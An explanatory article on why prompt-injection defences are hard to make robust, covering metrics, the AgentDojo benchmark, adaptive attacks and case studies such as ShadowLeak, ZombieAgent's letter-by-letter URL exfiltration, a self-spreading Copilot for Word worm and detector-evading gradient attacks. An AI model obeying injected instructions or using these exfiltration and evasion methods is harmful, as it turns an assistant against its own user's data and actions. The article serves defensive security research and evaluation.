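# What makes a defence against prompt injection robust, and why a working attack does not guarantee one

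## Prompt injection and the defences proposed against it

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. The attacker places instructions in the model's input so that the model does the attacker's task instead of the intended one. In September 2022, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed the name for a trick that Riley Goodside had posted on Twitter the day before. Goodside had asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate an English passage into French. The passage contained an instruction to output something else, and GPT-3 followed it.

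Goodside's trick is direct prompt injection, in which the user types the malicious instructions. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker never interacts with the application but plants instructions in content that the model will retrieve later, such as a web page, a code repository or an email. The victim is then an ordinary user who has done nothing unusual. Greshake and colleagues named assistants that read and send email as a target, and pointed out that such an assistant could spread the injection to the next mailbox, as a computer worm does.

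Suppose an assistant can read and send one person's email through two tools, which are functions that software runs when the model calls for them. The user asks for a summary of the morning's inbox. One of the forty messages is from a stranger and contains a line asking for the latest supplier invoice to be forwarded to an outside address. The attacker needed only the user's email address to send this message, not a password. If the model treats the line as part of the mail, it only mentions the odd request in its summary, but if it treats the line as an instruction, it sends the invoice. Summarising the inbox is the user task, and forwarding the invoice is the injected task.

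OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) concerns an agent (a model that acts through tools) that clicks and types inside the user's own browser. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* reports that in one of the company's internal demonstrations, an automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. The agent came across the email during a routine job and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead of writing the out-of-office reply the user wanted.

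### Jailbreaking is a different attack

In a jailbreak, the user tries to get past the model developer's rules, such as a rule against explaining how to make napalm. In indirect prompt injection, a third party turns the system against its user. Direct injection is closer to jailbreaking because the attacker is the user in both cases, but the target differs. Goodside's passage overrode an application's instruction to translate, not one of OpenAI's safety rules. Under the test in a March 2024 post collected in Willison's *Prompt injection* (2025), an attack is prompt injection only if the application joins trusted and untrusted text into one prompt.

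Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that OWASP, which publishes widely used rankings of software risks, counts jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in its 2025 list. The techniques also overlap. Willison observes that an injection can sometimes jailbreak a model, and that jailbreaking methods can break defences against injection.

The distinction matters most to anyone buying or building a defence. A detector trained on jailbreaks learns to detect requests for forbidden things, but the invoice message is polite and contains nothing forbidden. It is an attack only because of its origin, since the user might legitimately give the assistant the same instruction.

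### One stream of tokens

Applications of this kind build their prompts by joining strings. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, write a prompt as *s* ‖ *x*, where *s* is the instruction, *x* is the data and ‖ means that one string follows directly on the other. For the inbox assistant, *s* is the request for a summary and *x* is the text of forty messages. An attacker who controls part of the data can extend the whole to

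*s* ‖ *x* ‖ *z* ‖ *s*ₑ ‖ *x*ₑ

where *s*ₑ and *x*ₑ are an instruction and data of the attacker's own, and *z* is a separator: any run of text that makes the model likelier to take what follows as a fresh command. The separator can be empty. The attack succeeds when the model's response to the whole string completes the injected task. The string carries no reliable record of who wrote which part.

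Programmers have met the same confusion before in SQL, the formal language many web applications use to query their databases. Careless applications build each query by pasting a visitor's input into a command. A visitor who types a quotation mark and then a command can close the pasted string early, and the database runs the rest as code. In Willison's example, a malicious username deletes the table of users. Parameterised queries prevent this. The programmer sends the command with a placeholder for the username and sends the username separately. The database fixes the structure of the command before it binds the value, so no username can become a command.

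*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) groups prompt injection with buffer overflows, SQL injection and cross-site scripting, all of which mix data with control. Engineers contained the older attacks by imposing structure rather than by getting better at recognising malicious input. This works for SQL because it has a grammar that lets a parser tell a command from a value. Natural language has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

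In his original post, Willison wished for an interface that would take the instructions as one parameter and the data as another. One OpenAI model of the time already accepted an "instruction" and an "input" separately, but injections placed in the input still worked. In April 2023 he added a note saying that such parameterised prompts were extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the current architecture of language models.

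On 8 December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. The article argues that a model does not distinguish internally between data and instructions, because it only ever predicts the next token. It is therefore "very possible" that prompt injection will never be mitigated as completely as parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the security term "confused deputy", which means a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but with a language model they can only reduce the likelihood and impact of the trick. Where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong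 component.

This argument is hedged and rests on how present models work. It does not prove that a cure is impossible, but it has held up so far. OpenAI would profit from announcing a cure, yet in a statement quoted by eWeek it compares prompt injection to scams on the web and calls it unlikely ever to be fully solved. In July 2026, Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) reported that the prevailing view among security researchers was still that prevention is out of reach. If that is right, it is more useful to ask how far a defence lowers the chance of success or the damage, and against which attacker, than to ask whether it cures prompt injection.

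### Three families of defence

An input filter, also called a detector, is a rule or model that checks incoming text and blocks or cleans anything that looks like an injection. For the inbox assistant, it would scan each of the forty messages before the model processes it.

Instruction separation is any method meant to make the model treat some text as instructions and other text only as data. The developer might wrap the data in special markers and tell the model not to follow any instructions between them, or train the model to ignore instructions in retrieved content.

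Action limits are rules about which actions a model may carry out. Ordinary code outside the model enforces them, so they still apply when an attacker controls the model's output. The software might withhold the tool for sending messages when the user has asked only for a summary, or block messages to recipients the user has not approved.

Other papers group these defences differently. Jia and colleagues distinguish detection-based defences, which are input filters, from prevention-based defences, which are mostly forms of instruction separation. Narisetty and colleagues call both "in-band", because they operate on the model or on the channel that the attacker writes to, and call action limits "out-of-band". In the NCSC post, David C leans towards action limits, advising designers to put more effort into deterministic safeguards on what the system can do and less into keeping malicious content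 away from the model. A filter depends on recognising the attack, instruction separation depends on the model's behaviour, and action limits depend on somebody having written the right rules.

### Attack success, false alarms and utility

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the system carries out the injected task. The two denominators can give very different figures. Suppose a tester writes five versions of the invoice message for each of twenty test inboxes, making a hundred attempts. If the assistant forwards the invoice ten times, in eight of the inboxes, the rate is 10% of attempts but 40% of attacked tasks. The 40% figure is more relevant when an attacker can send all five versions to the same inbox.

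OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes an email-borne injection against ChatGPT, reported by outside researchers, that worked 50% of the time in testing. That rate applies to one attack combined with one user request, which was for deep research on the day's emails. A different message or request could have given a very different rate. Some injected tasks also have no clear pass or fail. If the attacker wants a text summarised, for example, the output gets a graded score, so Jia and colleagues report an "attack success value", the average score on the injected tasks.

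Evaluating a filter takes two further figures. The false positive rate is the share of clean messages that the filter flags. The false negative rate is the share of malicious messages, those that contain injections, that it lets through. If a filter flags 20 of 1,000 clean emails and misses 15 of 100 malicious ones, its false positive rate is 2% and its false negative rate is 15%.

At a false positive rate of two per cent, a user who receives a hundred genuine emails a day would have about two of them wrongly held back every day. These would most likely be messages that resemble the attack, such as a supplier asking the user to pass an invoice on to the accounts department. A false negative doesn't always lead to a successful attack, because the model may still ignore the message that got past the filter, or an action limit may stop the email from going out. The filter's false negative rate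 therefore differs from the whole system's attack success rate, and a proposal that reports only one of them leaves the other unknown.

Utility is how well the defended system does its ordinary work. For the inbox assistant, that could be the share of summaries that are accurate and complete. A defence that deletes all incoming mail has an attack success rate of zero but no utility, so neither number alone is enough to judge a defence. Jia and colleagues add that comparing a defended model only with another model can mislead, because both may be equally poor, so they want models scored against known correct answers.

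### What AgentDojo contains

Several defences for tool-using agents have been tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark from ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes four simulated environments: a Slack workspace, a travel agency, a bank, and an office workspace with email, calendar and cloud drive. Together they contain 74 tools, 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same environment gives 629 security test cases, 240 of them in the office workspace. Some resemble the invoice example. In one, the user asks how many appointments there are today, and a planted text tells the agent to email a security code to the attacker.

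Each environment has placeholders for attack text in places an outsider could realistically control, such as the body of an email, and the benchmark fills the ones that the agent will encounter while doing the user task. When the run ends, ordinary code checks the agent's output and the state of the environment, such as whether an email was sent or money was transferred. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a second language model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

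The benchmark reports three figures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent solves when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it solves the user task without harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which it carries out the injected task. When a tester tries several attacks, a case can count as broken if any one of them works, which is closer to what a persistent attacker achieves.

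The 2024 scores describe models that are long out of date, but they show why attack success rates should be read alongside the share of user tasks a model solves. Command R+ carried out the injected task in under 1% of cases, but it solved only about 25% of the user tasks. GPT-4o solved 69% and carried out the injected task in 48% of cases. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weak models often cannot complete the attacker's task even when the injection has worked, so a low attack success rate does not by itself show that a model is secure. Success rates also varied widely around the average. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time in the Slack environment and never on one travel task, which required the agent to book an expensive hotel and also to email out the user's personal details.

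AgentDojo is still in use, but scores from different years may not be comparable. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 combinations of tasks, while the original version had 629. *StepGuard* (2026) measures attack success and utility on AgentDojo and also uses AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with longer and more open-ended tasks. AgentDyn includes some helpful third-party instructions, so a defence that makes the agent ignore every instruction it finds in data will fail the user on such tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues intended AgentDojo as a framework to which others would add attacks aimed at particular defences. Running only the attacks that come with it is a static test, which uses a fixed set of attacks chosen without regard to the defence.

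### What a proposal has to specify

Suppose a vendor says its filter for the inbox assistant stops 98% of prompt injections. Nobody can judge that claim without more information, even if the vendor reported the figure honestly.

First, it leaves out what the filter is supposed to protect. Narisetty and colleagues list two kinds of asset: the integrity of consequential actions, such as sending mail or moving money, and the confidentiality of the data the agent can reach. Both are at stake in the inbox, because the attacker wants a private document and needs the assistant to send an email to get it. But an attacker might also want only to falsify the summary, for instance by having the assistant leave out a complaint or call a fraudulent offer sound. Greshake and colleagues count manipulated summaries among the threats. A rule that blocks outgoing mail protects the invoice but not the summary,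 and anyone who proposes such a rule should state that limit.

The claim also needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and controls, and what resources they have. Here the attacker wants the invoice and controls the text of an email. How much the 98% figure means depends heavily on whether the attacker knows which filter is installed and whether they can send one message or a thousand. Narisetty and colleagues assume an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and changes the attack to defeat it but cannot alter the model or the code that enforces the rules. They treat the user's own typing as trustworthy and acknowledge that this can be wrong. A user may paste in text copied from the attacker's web page, and a defence that trusts whatever the user types would then trust the attacker's text.

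Defences can also make an agent less useful. When Debenedetti and colleagues put an off-the-shelf detector in front of GPT-4o, it raised so many false alarms that the share of security cases in which the agent still completed the user task fell from 50% to 21%. Defences can have other drawbacks that a filter's error rates don't measure, such as delay, extra computation, the work of rebuilding an application, or having to ask the user for approval every time an invoice goes to a new accountant. David C advises buyers to avoid any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection and to look for suppliers who understand how their product reduces it. The mailbox owner needs an estimate of the remaining risk to decide whether to give the assistant the sending tool at all.

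## Why a working attack does not give a working defence

Many defences start from a demonstrated attack. For example, a researcher shows that a particular email makes an assistant leak an invoice, and the developers change the system until that email no longer works. They then announce a fix, although they have only shown that it stops that one email.

### From some input to every input

Let *A* be the set of inputs the attacker can send under the threat model. For the inbox assistant, *A* contains every email a stranger could write.

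1. A working attack shows that at least one input in *A* makes the undefended system carry out the injected task.
2. A defence is a claim about the whole of *A*: on the defended system, no input succeeds.
3. Sending the known attack again and watching it fail confirms that claim for one member of *A*.
4. The attacker chooses the next input, and will look for one that the fix does not cover.

Blocking one attack is therefore weak evidence that a defence works, unless there is reason to think that whatever stopped that attack will also stop the others.

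The second premise may look unfair, since a careful vendor would not promise that nothing will ever get through. The vendor might claim only that finding a working input now takes more effort than the attacker will make. That claim is reasonable, but the blocked email doesn't support it either, because it doesn't show how much effort it takes to find the next working input. If changing one word is enough, it takes almost none.

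The third premise is generous to the defender, because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same email can work on one run and fail on the next. If an attack worked half the time before the fix, a single failure afterwards is very weak evidence that the fix works, since the attack would have failed half the time anyway. If the fix had no effect, seven failures in a row would happen by chance less than once in a hundred.

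The fourth premise separates security testing from ordinary testing. A company that tests its assistant on a thousand typical emails learns something about how it will handle the next typical email. An attacker's email is not drawn from the same population, because the attacker chose it for its chance of getting past the defence.

The further reason to trust a fix usually comes from knowing how it works. Programmers trust parameterised queries on that basis, even though nobody has tested one with every possible username.

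### Trivially bypassable and merely imperfect

A defence is trivially bypassable if a small change to the attack defeats it and anyone who reads the defence's description could make that change. A defence is imperfect if some attacks get past it. Every trivially bypassable defence is imperfect, but getting past an imperfect defence can still take the attacker a great deal of work.

A filter's error rate alone doesn't show how well it will hold up against an attacker. Suppose two filters each miss 2 out of 100 malicious emails in a test. One fails at random, so any attack has a 2% chance of getting through on each attempt. The other catches everything in English, and the two emails it missed were in Welsh. An attacker who learns this can write in Welsh and get through every time. Against the filter that fails at random, the same attacker needs fifty emails on average, and somebody may notice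 the failed attempts.

The random filter is still unsafe, because fifty independent attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one success. Willison argues that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because an attacker will find the 1% that works. This is hard to dispute where attempts are free and failures go unnoticed. Where each attempt costs money or risks exposure, an imperfect defence is worth having, though mostly not if it is trivial to bypass.

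### Five fixes for the inbox assistant

The developers of the inbox assistant could respond to the stranger's request for the invoice in several ways.

The crudest defence is to block any email containing the stranger's exact sentence. This removes one string from *A*, so the attack works again once the attacker changes a word.

Blocking keywords stops more attacks. A filter that blocks every email containing both "forward" and "invoice" catches many English wordings of the attack, but it also loses a fair amount of real mail from suppliers. An attacker can still get past it by using a synonym or another language.

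The developers might then write thousands of paraphrases of the request and train a classifier on them. A good classifier will also catch wordings that they never wrote, so the attacker will need more than a synonym to restore the attack. But all the paraphrases are plain requests from a stranger. The attacker can restore the attack by keeping the goal and changing the pretext, for instance by presenting the transfer as a routine step in the company's own archiving.

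Another option is to block one way of sending data out, whatever the attack's wording. Ordinary code could stop the assistant from forwarding messages and attachments. No pretext gets round that, but the assistant can still write replies, so the attacker asks it to copy the invoice's contents into one. Willison describes a real case in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which let an agent send email to the user's own inbox without approval. Those emails could include images hosted elsewhere, and when the user opened an email, the request for the image could carry data to an attacker. The email product Superhuman restricted where images could come from, but it permitted the site that hosts Google Forms, and a form there would record whatever the request contained.

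Finally, the developers can take away the sending tool. No email, however worded, can then make the assistant send the invoice to anyone. The attacker has to find another way to get the invoice out that the developers overlooked, such as an image in the displayed summary, or pursue a different goal, such as a false summary. The user, however, has to send every reply by hand.

If the developers rerun the stranger's original email after each of these five changes, the attack fails every time. The test therefore can't distinguish a filter that one changed word would defeat from a design in which the assistant cannot send anything. To tell them apart, the developers have to ask what each fix removed and whether the attacker needed it. An attacker can easily reword an email but may struggle to find another way to get data out of the system.

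### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack that the security company reported on 18 June 2025. It targeted Deep Research, a mode of OpenAI's ChatGPT that spends up to half an hour reading websites and, if the user connects one, a mailbox. The attacker sent an email with instructions hidden in its formatting. When the user asked for research on the day's emails, the agent took an employee's name and address from another message, added them to a URL on the attacker's server and opened it. Web servers commonly log the URLs that visitors request, so the attacker only had to read the log. The request came from OpenAI's machines, so the victim's employer could not see it.

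The agent refused a plain request and then a disguised one, and Radware needed several more rounds before the attack email worked every time in repeated tests. By the definitions above, ChatGPT's safeguards at that point were imperfect but not trivially bypassable. According to Radware, though, many other versions of the working email would also have succeeded.

OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, the company barred ChatGPT from altering web addresses. ChatGPT would open an address only as it found it and would refuse to add anything, even when explicitly instructed to. Like the ban on forwarding in the inbox example, this rule restricted a channel, so it removed the step ShadowLeak relied on without having to recognise the attacker's wording.

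On 26 September, less than two months after the fix, Radware reported a way round it. In the attack described in Radware's *ZombieAgent*, the attacker prepares a set of addresses, one for each letter and digit, and puts them in the email. ChatGPT then opens them in the order that spells out the private data. ChatGPT never alters an address, so it can leak the data without breaking the rule. OpenAI blocked this method on 16 December.

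OpenAI's rule guaranteed that the agent would not change an address, but the user needed a guarantee that private data would not influence which addresses the agent opened. A choice among *N* prepared addresses conveys log₂ *N* bits of information. If the attacker prepares one address for each of the 26 letters, the ten digits and a space, *N* is 37 and each request leaks about 5.2 bits, or one character. ShadowLeak could send a whole record in a single request. The rule therefore made the theft slower and more conspicuous, which helps, but a name or a password is short enough to steal one character at a time.

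The bypass was also already public. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* says its author, a security researcher who had reported leaks of this kind to OpenAI in 2023, described the trick of using one address per letter that same year. The change was small, and the rule's own description suggested it. The rule therefore comes very close to the definition of trivially bypassable, even though it was sensible and the software may have enforced it perfectly.

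OpenAI described a stricter check in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026). An independent crawler with no access to users' conversations keeps an index of public web addresses. The agent may open an address automatically only if that exact address is in the index. Otherwise, it has to try another site, or the user sees a warning first. OpenAI reasons that an address that was already public is unlikely to contain one user's secrets. It says the check guarantees only that the agent will not quietly leak user data through the address itself, and that the check does not make web pages trustworthy.

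Some data can still leak. Embrace The Red points out that anyone with a moderately large website probably has 36 indexed pages, enough to represent every letter and digit, and that OpenAI's technical paper acknowledges the trick. Refusing to open the same address twice in one session would make the attack harder still. Each fix has left the attacker a narrower channel for leaking data, and the latest comes with a much more exact statement of what it covers.

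Anthropic's Claude had a similar problem. Its tool for fetching web pages could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already fetched. In July 2026 Willison reported that Ayush Paul had used a site of nested links, which Claude followed letter by letter, to obtain the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and removed the tool's ability to follow links from fetched pages.

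### The Copilot for Word worm

OpenAI and Anthropic changed what their agents could do. Microsoft's attempts to stop a worm in Copilot for Word show what can happen when a fix leaves the agent's abilities unchanged.

The Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy hid instructions in a Word document as small white text on a white background. Word removes the formatting before it passes the text to Copilot, so the model reads text that a human reader cannot see. According to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*, anyone who used the document as source material for a new report got financial figures cut in half. The hidden text also told Copilot to copy the instructions into the new report. According to Måløy, quoted in Willison (2026), that report can then infect further documents without the original.

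Måløy reported the attack to Microsoft on 6 March 2026. In early April the company released a new version of the editing feature, and Måløy's original wording stopped working. A reworded version worked, and Microsoft opened a second case the day after he reported it. On 14 July Microsoft upgraded the underlying model to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By 15 July Måløy had made the attack work on the new model too. The attack still worked when he went public on 28 July, 144 days after his first report, according to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*.

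He has withheld the exact wording, so outsiders cannot repeat the test, but Microsoft's decision to open a second case is a good sign that the rewording was real. The April release stopped the reported attack, yet one person defeated it with a new phrasing. The July fix is stranger because it is a new model, which behaves differently on every input, and nobody can identify exactly what it removed.

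Måløy's explanation is that a model has to read untrusted text to judge it, and by then the text has already influenced the output. Putting a separate detector in front of the model only moves the problem to the detector, which would need to be about as capable as the model it protects. That may be too pessimistic about detectors in general, but it fits what happened to Microsoft.

### Thousands of attacks, few techniques

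Blocking one attack proves little, so developers collect thousands of attacks and train the model to resist them all. They do this with automated red-teaming, in which a program attacks their own system to find weaknesses. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a more successful attacker produces a better-defended model.

They ran two published attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against the small open model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice cases. Both programs write attacks and use reinforcement learning, receiving a reward whenever an attack works and gradually producing more like it. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the cases and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

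He and colleagues then retrained a separate copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies against three attack methods that had not been used in training. One method used a fixed set of injections, and the other two repeatedly rewrote the injection, making up to about 250 attempts per case. The test used 40 cases from AgentDojo, chosen because simple attacks had already succeeded in them against the undefended Qwen3-4B. The results therefore describe known weak spots and are a poor guide to average risk.

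Under the most successful of the three methods, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection carried out the injected task in 47.5% of cases, compared with 27.5% for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's collection. He and colleagues repeated the comparison on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and with a second training method, supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy correct actions. They also built their own attack program, PIPETTE-Red.

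| Worst-case share of the 40 cases hijacked | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but one case in forty is 2.5 percentage points, so only the first row shows a gap of more than two cases. Even there the gap is 19 cases against 11. The low figures for fine-tuning also came with a loss of ability. On RL-Hammer's attacks, it cut the share of ordinary tasks that Llama-3.1-8B could complete from about 40% to 15%, and an agent that fails at most tasks will fail at some of the attacker's too. The experiment shows that a collection can grow by two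 thirds without making the model any safer, but it doesn't establish that more attacks make a worse defence.

He and colleagues trace this to repetition. An attack program gets the same reward for its thousandth use of a trick as for its first, so once it finds one that works, such as pretending that the user's task is already finished, the reward encourages it to use that trick everywhere. Both programs include measures meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it could satisfy such a measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on the results is therefore trained on thousands of versions of a few techniques, much like the classifier trained on paraphrases of the invoice request.

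To test the explanation, the team had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent. A statistical method reduced these descriptions to a short list of basic techniques, and another model graded, from 0 to 1, how fully the list explained a separate set of attacks. If a program kept finding new techniques, its score should have kept rising. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stayed flat or fell after the first two of nine rounds.

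PIPETTE-Red includes this score in the reward. A successful attack earns a bonus proportional to 1 minus the score, so the bonus is large for a new trick and almost zero for one already on the list. The program reached about 0.60 on the same measure. It also collected the most attacks of the three on Qwen3-4B, 8,299, and the models trained on them were the hardest to hijack in every row of the table. Evidently, training on a large collection of attacks does not weaken the defence if the attacks differ from one another.

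Repetition may not be the only cause of the gap, and He and colleagues do not claim that it is. The programs also sample cases differently, and nobody has checked the grading model against human judgement. But other researchers have a similar concern. *AutoPI* (2026) presents a red-teaming method designed to find substantially different attacks, on the grounds that developers reuse the results as training data. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* suggests that the number of distinct techniques in a vendor's tests is more useful to a buyer than the number of successful attacks.

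Training on varied attacks does not guarantee protection against all attacks. He and colleagues also developed a fuller training method that teaches the agent to check, before each action, whether it serves the user's request. They tested the method on three models against attackers that kept rewriting their injections, and the worst model still carried out the injected task in 4 of the 40 cases. All the training attacks came from runs against the undefended model, so they cannot expose a weakness that appears only after retraining, as the paper acknowledges.

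### Doesn't one exploit often lead to a full fix?

A software engineer might object that ordinary security work works this way. Somebody reports an exploit, a developer finds the bug behind it, and a patch solves the problem, even though nobody has tested every input.

A working attack can lead to a working defence when it exposes a cause that the developer can remove. If a program writes past the end of its memory because nobody checked the size of an image, every attack through that flaw depends on the missing check. Adding the check in the right place stops all of them, including those nobody has written yet. The exploit helps the developer find the cause, but confidence in the patch comes from understanding the code.

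Even in ordinary software, developers often patch a flaw without fixing its cause. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, reviews the "zero-days" that attackers exploit before the vendor has a patch. Stone (2021), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, calls a patch correct if it ends all exploitation of a flaw, and comprehensive if it also covers every variant. Of the 24 zero-days detected in 2020, six were closely related to flaws already made public, and vendors had failed to fix three properly after learning of them. Some exploits needed only a line or two of new code to work again.

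One of Stone's examples concerns FreeType, a library for displaying fonts. In 2014 a researcher reported that an image embedded in a font could make the library set aside too little memory. The patch limited the image's width and height, but applied the limit after the program had cut both numbers from 32 bits to 16. In 2020 attackers exploited the difference between the original numbers and the shortened ones. The new patch applied the same limit to the original numbers, which would have prevented both attacks if FreeType had done it in 2014.

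Microsoft fared worse with the old JavaScript engine in Internet Explorer. One group exploited four closely related flaws in it in about two years, and one of the patches released during that time failed to stop the demonstration it was meant to block.

Stone (2022) found the same pattern in the first half of 2022, when at least nine of 18 exploited zero-days were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched. In some cases the patch blocked the path the sample exploit took but left the underlying fault in place. Google put the share of variants above 40% for 2022 as a whole (Paganini, 2023, *In 2022, more than 40% of zero-day exploits used in the wild*).

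These figures count only flaws that attackers went on to exploit, so they leave out patches that held and don't show that half of all patches fail. They do show that blocking an exploit is weak evidence that the underlying flaw is fixed, even when engineers can read every line of the code. Stone recommends analysing the root cause and then searching for variants before trusting the patch.

An application built on a language model contains both kinds of problem. The tool that opens web addresses is ordinary code, so when Paul's attack showed that it followed links from fetched pages, Anthropic could find that ability and delete it. The model's tendency to follow instructions in a document isn't in one place where a developer could find and delete it. Microsoft replaced the entire model in July, and Måløy needed a day to get an attack working against the new one.

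## The adaptive attacker

Each time Microsoft changed Copilot, Måløy adjusted the attack and tried again. An attacker who does this is called adaptive, and security researchers judge a defence by how well it withstands adaptive attackers.

A fully adaptive attacker knows how the defence works, revises the attack after seeing what each attempt does, and has a budget that testers have not artificially limited. The assumption that the attacker knows the defence comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A design is hard to keep secret, and it is harder to replace than a key if it leaks. For the inbox assistant, this means assuming that the attacker knows which filter the developers installed and what instructions they wrap around the emails.

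Attackers can succeed more often when they know how a defence works. One defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a dummy request to summarise what the tools returned. It flags any tool call that the agent makes in both runs, because such a call probably came from the retrieved text. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked MELON with an automated search. The search succeeded in 76% of cases without any information about MELON, and in 95% with full access to its paper and code. The rate rose because the search soon found injections that took effect only during the user's real task.

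The attacker's assumed computing budget is large but finite. Ciphers are secure in practice because breaking them would take more computation than anyone has. Nasr and colleagues accept that kind of security, but they do not consider a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it within a day.

### Static, generic and transferred attacks

Developers often report tests that sound as demanding as this but aren't. In a static test, the attacker doesn't revise the attack, and a defence can appear effective when the model itself is resisting. AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini in Nasr and colleagues' tests, even with no defence installed, so a filter that did nothing would have scored perfectly. Their search succeeded against the same undefended model in 75% of cases.

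A developer might instead run a powerful published attack program without adjusting it to the defence. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, measured how much that adjustment raises the success rate. Their generic program produced strings of near-gibberish that push a model towards the injected task. A filter that blocks improbable text caught many of them, and the attack succeeded in 24% of test cases on an agent built on the small model Vicuna-7B. They then switched to a method that also keeps the string readable, to get past the filter, and the rate rose to 76%.

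An attacker can also develop an injection against a model they can study, then try it on the target. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, injections optimised on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. When a search was run directly against GPT-5, at least one of four independent attempts succeeded on about 30% of task pairs.

The gap was still there in November 2026. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) report that injections reused from a public contest run by the company Gray Swan now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. But their new automated attacker succeeded in 34 of 100 scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the new scenarios use harmless injected tasks, such as logging a made-up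 blood pressure reading, and the researchers had switched off the protections outside the model. Still, a developer who saw only the first figure might well conclude that the problem was solved.

### What the attacker can see

Knowing a design is different from having access to the running system. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access:

- With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters, can watch its internal states and can calculate how a change in the input would change the output. Anyone has this access to a model whose developer publishes the weights.
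- With black-box access and scores, the attacker can only send inputs, but gets back numbers as well as answers, such as the probability of each possible next word or a filter's confidence that an email is malicious.
- With generation-only access, the attacker sees the final output, meaning the text, the action or the filter's verdict.

A filter's scores show an attacker whether they are making progress. If the filter blocks everything above 0.5 and a new wording lowers the score from 0.98 to 0.71, the attacker knows to continue in that direction. Without the scores, the attacker would see only that both wordings were blocked.

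Seeing the target model's written reasoning also helps an attacker. When Kurakin and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash to attack a copy of itself, the target resisted the first 150 queries in 73% of scenarios when its reasoning was hidden and 61% when it was visible.

Somebody who emails a stranger's assistant may have less than generation-only access. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) models an attacker who learns only whether an injection succeeded, for example by whether a payment arrives. This attacker also doesn't know what the user will ask for, so a single injection has to work across many requests.

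### Four ways to run the same loop

Most adaptive attacks repeat four steps. The attacker proposes candidate injections, scores them by trying them on the target, selects the most promising, and updates the method for producing the next batch. Someone attacking the inbox assistant might propose ten pretexts for forwarding the invoice, notice that the assistant came closest to complying with two, and write ten variations on those.

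Gradient methods do this with calculus and need white-box access. In Zhan and colleagues' version, the attacker adds a string *S* to the injected instruction and chooses a target, the opening words of a response in which the agent announces that it will use the attacker's tool. The program looks for the *S* that minimises

*L*(attack) = −log *P*(target | prompt containing *S*)

The loss is zero if the model is certain to produce the target and grows as the target becomes less likely. The gradient estimates which substitutions of tokens would reduce it. To get past a detector as well, the program minimises

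α *L*(attack) + (1 − α) *L*(detect)

where *L*(detect) is the corresponding loss for a verdict of "harmless" and α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two aims. The second formula is adaptation in its most literal form, because the defence appears as a term in the attacker's objective.

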